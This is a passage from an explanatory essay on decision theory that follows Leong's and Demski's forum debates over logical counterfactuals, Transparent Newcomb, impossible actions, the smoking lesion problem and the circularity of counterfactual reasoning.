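Whether the relaxation is needed depends on whether a simulation of the agent *is* the agent. If it is, a two-boxer does see a full box, inside the predictor's simulation, and the original wording already covers this case. Leong thought theorists shouldn't assume that a simulation is the agent, because it only has to make the same decisions in the relevant problems to predict the agent and could differ in every other way. Another commenter objected that there is no sharp line between a person and a simulation, so decision theory can't have different rules for each. Leong replied that a forged autograph is still a forgery even if it matches the real one atom for atom.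 He accepted that the boundary might be fuzzy and that some simulations might count as the agent in some sense.

In *Does dissolving Newcomb's Paradox matter*, a 2025 forum discussion, a commenter defends something close to the relaxed reading without relying on simulations. The commenter argues that an agent that learns of a prediction about itself is free to defy it. If it does, the situation in which it heard a correct prediction never actually occurred. So the agent in front of the full box needn't conclude that it has to one-box. What it would do there determines whether the situation actually occurs or is only considered by the predictor.

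Other readers thought that perfect prediction leaves no choice. One told Leong that an agent facing a perfect predictor will either one-box or not, however it justifies this to itself. Leong replied by restoring a sentence he had accidentally left out of the post. It proposed asking whether the agent *made* the best choice instead of which choice it should make. The first question makes sense even if the agent could do only one thing, as long as there is something to compare its action with.

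He developed this answer in *Reference Post*, a short piece on trivial decision problems. There he describes a student who has an exam in a week and reasons that there's no harm in going to the beach, because the result was settled at the beginning of time. Leong says the student can consider only what actually happens, which leaves one action and one result, or consider alternatives, which gives several actions, each with its own result. The student's mistake is to mix the two by treating the action as open and the result as fixed.

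### Which statements hold in every counterfactual?

Leong discussed the role of convention in his next post, *Counterfactuals as a matter of Social Convention* (November 30, 2019). He argued that some sentences in a decision problem describe only the actual world, some also describe every alternative the reader should consider, and some are ambiguous.

For example, "Omega is a perfect predictor" (Omega is the usual name for the predictor) suggests that Omega would be right whatever the agent chose. But "you find out from an infallible source that Omega will predict your choice correctly" might be true only of the choice the agent actually makes. Similarly, "the first box always contains $1,000" seems to hold whatever the agent chooses, but without "always" it may not. Statements of a game's rules usually hold whatever the players choose, since players normally try to win under fixed rules.

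His last example applies directly to Transparent Newcomb. The statement "The box in front of you contains $1 million" is ambiguous. It is much clearer to say first that the box contains either nothing or $1 million, and then that this time it contains the million. The first statement gives the possibilities across all the alternatives, and the second describes the actual world. If the second were meant to apply to every alternative, the first would have no purpose.

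Leong saw that this could support two objections to erasure. If the wording already shows which facts hold in every alternative, a theorist may not need to erase anything. The box is full in the actual world, but it doesn't have to be full in the alternatives. If the wording doesn't show this, the difficulty is an ambiguous problem statement, and the theorist has to settle what it means before deciding what to erase.

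Neither point changes the answer to Transparent Newcomb. Reading "the box is full" as a fact about the actual world alone allows the same alternatives as erasing it, and one-boxing still wins. But the justification for dropping the full box changes. In the January post, it had to be erased because it logically entailed the agent's choice, while the November post allows dropping it because of how people normally read such problems.

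Leong admitted that this should seem puzzling, since counterfactuals determine which decisions are good, and good decisions are surely more than a social convention. He said he thought he could resolve the puzzle in a later post. A commenter doubted that the distinctions mattered. The commenter argued that there is only one world and "could have been" exists only in people's models of it, so the paired sentences are equivalent, though some sound more confused than others. Leong largely shared the intuition that there is only one world, but he thought people could construct a meaningful notion of counterfactuals within their models, though not a unique one.

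## Who decides what to erase, and must every counterfactual be consistent?

In his January 2019 post, Leong largely ruled out impossible actions. He wrote that any claim about what could have been must ultimately relate to raw counterfactuals, since an inconsistent model could not have been, and that if no erasure produces consistent alternatives, there was never a decision problem to solve. Demski thought that some genuine decision problems do involve impossible actions, and the two argued about it at length in the comments. Seven months after the post, Leong no longer insisted that every useful counterfactual depends on a raw one.

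### Can an impossible action be an option?

Demski's motto was that "decisions are for making bad outcomes inconsistent". In his example, Omega, a perfect predictor, cooks only dishes that it predicts the diner will eat, and serves nothing if there are none. Suppose it serves pudding to someone who hates pudding. Since the diner knows that Omega is never wrong, they know they will eat the pudding. On Leong's view, eating it is then the only option. Demski thought the diner should refuse anyway, because Omega never serves pudding to people who would refuse it. Someone who would refuse is therefore served something else, or nothing, and never actually has to refuse.

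He made a similar point about how philosophers judge decision theories, using the smoking lesion problem. In the version from the Alignment Forum's *Smoking Lesion* entry, a genetic lesion tends to cause both smoking and lung cancer, and smoking itself does no harm. The person would rather smoke, with or without cancer. Because smoking is a sign of the lesion, an agent that follows evidential decision theory (EDT) abstains, giving up a pleasure without lowering its risk of cancer. Philosophers often count this against EDT.

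But in a population of EDT agents, nobody would choose to smoke, whether or not they had the lesion, so smoking would no longer be a sign of it. Demski had therefore called the problem ill-posed in an earlier post, *Smoking Lesion Steelman*. He told Leong that the motto counts in EDT's favor here, because EDT agents can't end up in the situation that is supposed to count against EDT.

Demski had to invent peculiar robots to get EDT agents into such a situation. Half of them like smoking and gain 10 from it, while the other half lose 1, the cost of something to smoke. A hunter with a list of serial numbers destroys every robot that likes smoking, whether or not it smokes, and each robot counts its own destruction as −100. The robots use their preferences when they choose, but their model of the world has no record of those preferences, so a robot can find out what it likes only from what it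 does. Every robot also occasionally smokes at random.

If the robots that like smoking always smoked, smoking would be strong evidence that the hunter was coming, and an EDT robot would avoid it. If they smoked only at random, smoking would be evidence of nothing, and they would all smoke. A reader of the post calculated that, with equal numbers of each type, the robots that like smoking end up smoking 1.5 times as often as the others. A robot that smokes then has a 60% chance of being on the list, so it values smoking at 10 − 60 = −50. A robot that abstains has a chance of about 50%, so it values abstaining at about −50 too. These robots therefore hardly ever smoke, although smoking would gain them 10 and wouldn't put anyone on the list. Causal decision theory gets this right, but Demski admitted that one could blame the robots' design instead of EDT.

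Leong distrusted reasoning from mottos. He thought that when an agent can't be in a situation, sometimes the problem is badly formulated and sometimes the impossibility is a real reason for or against a decision theory. Holding agents responsible for every situation they can't be in seemed to him a sign of deeper confusion.

He also objected to the wording, because any situation someone is in has to be consistent, so nobody can literally make their current situation inconsistent. He preferred to talk about inputs, as he had with Parfit's Hitchhiker. He admitted some tension between that approach and his claim that agents can take only consistent decisions, and proposed using the two together. The theorist erases information until a map from inputs to outputs captures everything relevant about the agent, and then compares the maps. In the dinner example, a map that pairs "pudding" with "refuse"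 keeps pudding off the table, which matches Demski's answer.

Demski thought "literally" was the right word. An agent that follows the chicken rule really would act differently if it proved what it was going to do, so it never finds such a proof. He added that "input" is a troublesome notion because the agent's own reasoning may be what predicts the action. This seems to be the stronger part of his objection. In the dinner case, the two descriptions differ only in wording, but a list of responses to what the agent sees has no entry for "I have just proved that I will eat the pudding".

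Leong's main challenge was to say which impossible actions count as options. A complete description of a deterministic world doesn't distinguish what the agent could have chosen from what was never possible.

Demski replied that the agent's algorithm settles this, because it works through a given set of outputs. In some proof-based theories, the set contains just "true" and "false", so nobody has to explain why the agent doesn't consider outputting 2. The designer of a robot likewise has a clear set of possible actions to program, even if the robot's code predicts its own choice. Demski considers it easy to list the actions but hard to work out the consequences of those the agent knows it won't take.

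Leong answered that an outside judge may fairly criticize an agent for not taking an action it never considered, and that some agents take shortcuts and never go through a list of actions. He is right about judging agents. If a programmer forgets to include castling in a chess program, a reviewer can still say that the program should have castled. But Demski was asking how to design an agent, and a designer can choose the outputs.

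Demski also expected most questions of interpretation to disappear once someone had stated a problem formally. Either the agent would have to forget something under the formalism, which struck him as odd, or a real problem about impossible actions would remain. Leong thought that a formal statement already contains an interpretation that needs defending, so he would have to justify the forgetting and Demski would have to justify caring about what happens in inconsistent situations.

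### How much does "forget something" narrow things down?

Leong conceded that he hadn't said how to determine what to erase. He thought his approach still had an advantage, because anyone who supplied that criterion would get logical counterfactuals "for free". Demski replied that one might as well say that anyone who supplied logical counterfactuals would get decision theory for free. He thought forgetting has so many free parameters that it hardly reduces the problem.

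The smoking robots can illustrate this, though neither man used them this way. Suppose that robots smoke if they like smoking and otherwise don't. A theorist wants to know whether a particular robot, which likes smoking, ought to smoke. Two premises fix what it does:

- P: this robot likes smoking.
- If P, then Q: if this robot likes smoking, it smokes. (And if it doesn't, it doesn't.)

Together these premises imply Q, that the robot smokes. To get a second alternative, the theorist has to erase something, and either premise will do.

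If the theorist keeps P and erases the rule connecting liking to smoking, the hunter destroys the robot in both alternatives. The robot ends with −90 if it smokes and −100 if it doesn't, so it should smoke. If the theorist instead keeps the rule and erases P, one alternative is a robot that likes smoking, smokes and ends with −90, and the other is a robot that doesn't like smoking, abstains and ends with 0. In that case, the robot should abstain.

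Both sets of alternatives are consistent, so we can't use consistency to choose between them. Keeping P seems better, since the question was about a robot that likes smoking. But the theorist needs a reason to prefer it, and "erase whatever fixes the action" doesn't give one. Leong's own examples differ in what he erases: in five-and-ten he erases a rule about how the agent behaves, and in Transparent Newcomb he also erases a fact about what it sees.

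Leong replied that deontology and virtue ethics have many free parameters too, and that nobody should expect much more at such a preliminary stage. He admitted that "for free" had been a slight exaggeration. Even with a criterion, he would have to explain why anyone should care about raw counterfactuals. He expected this to be much easier than explaining why they should care about inconsistent situations, since raw counterfactuals at least describe something that could exist.

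The comparison with ethics is a significant concession, because a deontologist who can't name any duties can't yet give advice. Leong's admission also doesn't quite match Demski's complaint, which was that the criterion might be no easier to find than logical counterfactuals themselves. Leong's examples don't resolve that doubt.

Another commenter asked how forgetting differs from an updateless approach such as UDT. Leong answered that UDT can't recommend anything without a decision tree and a method for finding which choices depend subjunctively on which others. He said he was looking for that method, and that any solution should fit naturally into UDT.

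The same commenter asked why there should be any good way to determine what to forget, other than analyzing each problem by hand. Such analysis relies on the theorist's view from outside, which the agent doesn't have. Leong said he would be quite pleased even if the technique never went beyond analysis by hand. If it explained most of people's existing intuitions about logical counterfactuals, it would show what they had been assuming and give critics something specific to dispute. He said he hadn't spent much time on how to choose what to forget. He was still trying to find out whether the direction was useful, and he didn't know whether he had convinced anyone else that it was.

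### Can the theorist stand outside the world?

Leong was working on how to turn a complete description of a world into a decision problem, and Demski on how an agent inside the problem could solve it. Leong said they were at different stages, because Demski was asking how agents should make good decisions while Leong was still asking what a good decision is. Demski disagreed, saying that he didn't claim to know what a good decision is either and that this was a large part of the confusion he was studying.

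He also did not think that a theorist can take the alternatives for granted. Transparent Newcomb more or less specifies its options and their consequences. Other problems are given only as source code, and what would have happened otherwise may not be obvious even to the theorist. Sometimes the stated alternatives are clearly wrong, and the theorist has to replace them.

Demski was uneasy about starting from complete descriptions because doing so assumes realizability, meaning that the true world is among the hypotheses someone is considering. A theorist inside the world can't safely assume this, so he wanted a decision theory that behaves well even when no complete description is available. His worry has little force for Newcomb's problem or five-and-ten, where the problem statement stipulates everything that matters, but it has more against Leong's hope of connecting textbook problems to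 real ones, because a real agent doesn't have a complete description of its surroundings.

### Leong's change of mind about consistency

In September 2019, Leong said he would "subtly contradict" the January post. He now regarded raw counterfactuals as an especially useful kind, but no longer as the source of whatever meaning the other kinds have.

His argument began with the Ship of Theseus, the puzzle about whether a ship is still the same ship after its owners have replaced every part. Leong thought the universe contains no answer, because people invented the category and can define it in whatever way is most useful. He thought the same of counterfactuals, because people construct the alternatives to what an agent actually does. Several definitions might therefore be worth having, each suited to a different question. Raw counterfactuals suit the very common question of which states of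 the world fit what we know. An inconsistent state can't be the true one, so it isn't among them.

He suggested several situations in which people might not want to require counterfactuals to be consistent. Realistic agents don't begin with a fixed list of possible worlds, since they choose their models partly in response to what they observe. An agent might also want to allow for mistakes in its own logic. And it is often unclear in advance which options are consistent. If an agent knows that it maximizes utility, choosing a worse option would contradict what it knows, but it can't tell which option is worse until it has evaluated them all. So it would help if the agent could evaluate every option, including those that turn out to be impossible.

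That raises the question of how an impossible situation can have a value. Leong suggested treating it as a data structure, a store of entries that a program can look up. His example was:

{mouse = alive, cat = alive, cat = dead}

If we read the two entries about the cat as statements in classical logic, they contradict each other, so anything follows from them, including that the mouse is dead. But a program that looks up the mouse finds only "alive". A utility function could likewise read the consistent part of the structure and ignore the rest.

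The trick works here because the value depends only on the mouse. If it depended on the cat, someone would have to decide which of the two entries the program should read, and that choice is as unconstrained as the choice of what to erase. Leong's difficulty was that he couldn't say why anyone should care which inconsistent data structure is best, unless it stands in for some consistent situation. He suspected that such structures might matter in their own right and had no good argument for it, but he thought that dismissing them without solid reasons had been too absolute. This brought him closer to Demski, who had wanted to evaluate impossible actions all along.

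Demski commented on this post too, comparing counterfactuals with probabilities. Many people hold that probability is subjective, but they still can't believe whatever they like, because a person's probabilities have to be consistent with each other. Counterfactuals might likewise be subjective and still obey constraints. The most basic constraint he mentioned was that someone who supposes they did what they in fact did should get what in fact happened. Leong said that their views were closer than Demski seemed to think. He also asked what the constraint meant, since one reading looked trivial to him and another circular.

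This requirement is weak. The agent in five-and-ten that takes the $5 because of a spurious proof satisfies it, since that agent expects $5 and gets $5, and its absurd belief about the $10 concerns an action it never takes. Demski preferred a broader requirement, that counterfactuals agree with the predictions an agent gets by conditioning on its actions. But an agent that is certain of its choice can't condition on the alternative, so the broader requirement doesn't rule out the absurd belief either. Demski acknowledged that his theory was "pretty boring" and didn't directly solve problems.

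### Can anyone explain counterfactuals without using them?

If people construct counterfactuals because they are useful, usefulness might also determine which ones they construct, and so what they erase. Leong took up this idea in *The Nature of Counterfactuals* by asking why agents don't construct crazy counterfactuals, such as that the world would explode if he published the post. The natural answer is that agents who reason like that would do worse than agents who don't.

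But "would do worse" is a claim about what would happen in various possible worlds, so it depends on which worlds count as possible. Suppose an agent considers only two worlds, the actual one and one with unicorns and fountains of gold. We can conclude that this agent would perform badly only by imagining how it would fare in worlds from our own list of possible worlds. An agent that uses a certain set of possible worlds will generally conclude that agents who use the same set decide well.

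Leong decided to accept the circle. He cited Eliezer Yudkowsky's defense of circular justification, and thought a circle might be no worse than a chain of reasons that stops. He also wanted the starting assumptions to remain open to revision. For example, Immanuel Kant held that people know certain things about space and time before any experience, and Einstein's theory of relativity later overturned some of them. Leong felt certain that he understood counterfactuals better, but he struggled to see how to develop a concrete theory from this insight, or even to explain how it helped.

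In 2022 Leong offered $1,000 for the best post on the idea that counterfactuals make sense only from within a counterfactual perspective. He wrote that working on the idea was lonely and that good feedback was hard to get. One participant in the discussion thought Leong had found only the ordinary circularity that appears whenever someone tries to justify knowledge down to its foundations. Leong suspected there was more to it, because counterfactuals, unlike a concept such as "chair", turn up everywhere in reasoning.

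If Leong is right, no neutral test of performance can settle what to erase. Logic alone can show whether a set of alternatives is consistent, but a theorist who says that one erasure gives better advice than another has already decided which alternatives to compare. In the smoking robots example, a theorist who keeps P finds that robots of the kind in question do better by smoking, while one who erases P finds that smokers do worse. Each theorist can cite a comparison that supports their choice, but that comparison depends on the choice. A criterion for what to erase could still exist, but it would have to rest either on something other than performance or on a judgment about possibility that the theorist simply accepts.

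The prize went to the forum user tailcalled, who looked for a way to avoid the circularity. *Some thoughts on “The Nature of Counterfactuals”* agrees that people invented counterfactuals, but denies that they invented causality. Evolution produces many organisms with slightly different DNA, and real causes determine what happens to them. No one has to imagine the alternatives, because the organisms exist side by side. When there are many similar agents to compare, this gives counterfactual reasoning a basis outside itself, but it doesn't show which differences between them matter. A population of the smoking robots would contain smokers and abstainers, and someone would still have to decide whether to compare all of them or only those that like smoking.

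In 2020 Jessica Taylor proposed "policy-dependent source code", in which an agent that imagines following a different policy also imagines having different code. This is close to Leong's replacement of f with f′. Leong called the proposal potentially promising but wanted to know what justified it. Many programs carry out the same policy, so the agent still needs to know which one to imagine.

*Towards a Formalisation of Logical Counterfactuals* borrows a method from causal models, where one changes one node's value in a graph and recalculates everything downstream. Its nodes are propositions, and its links are inferences. The post notes that an inference can need several premises and that the same proposition can be inferred in several ways, so the links can't run from each premise to its conclusion as they would in a causal graph. Its author described the scheme as "not workable as is".
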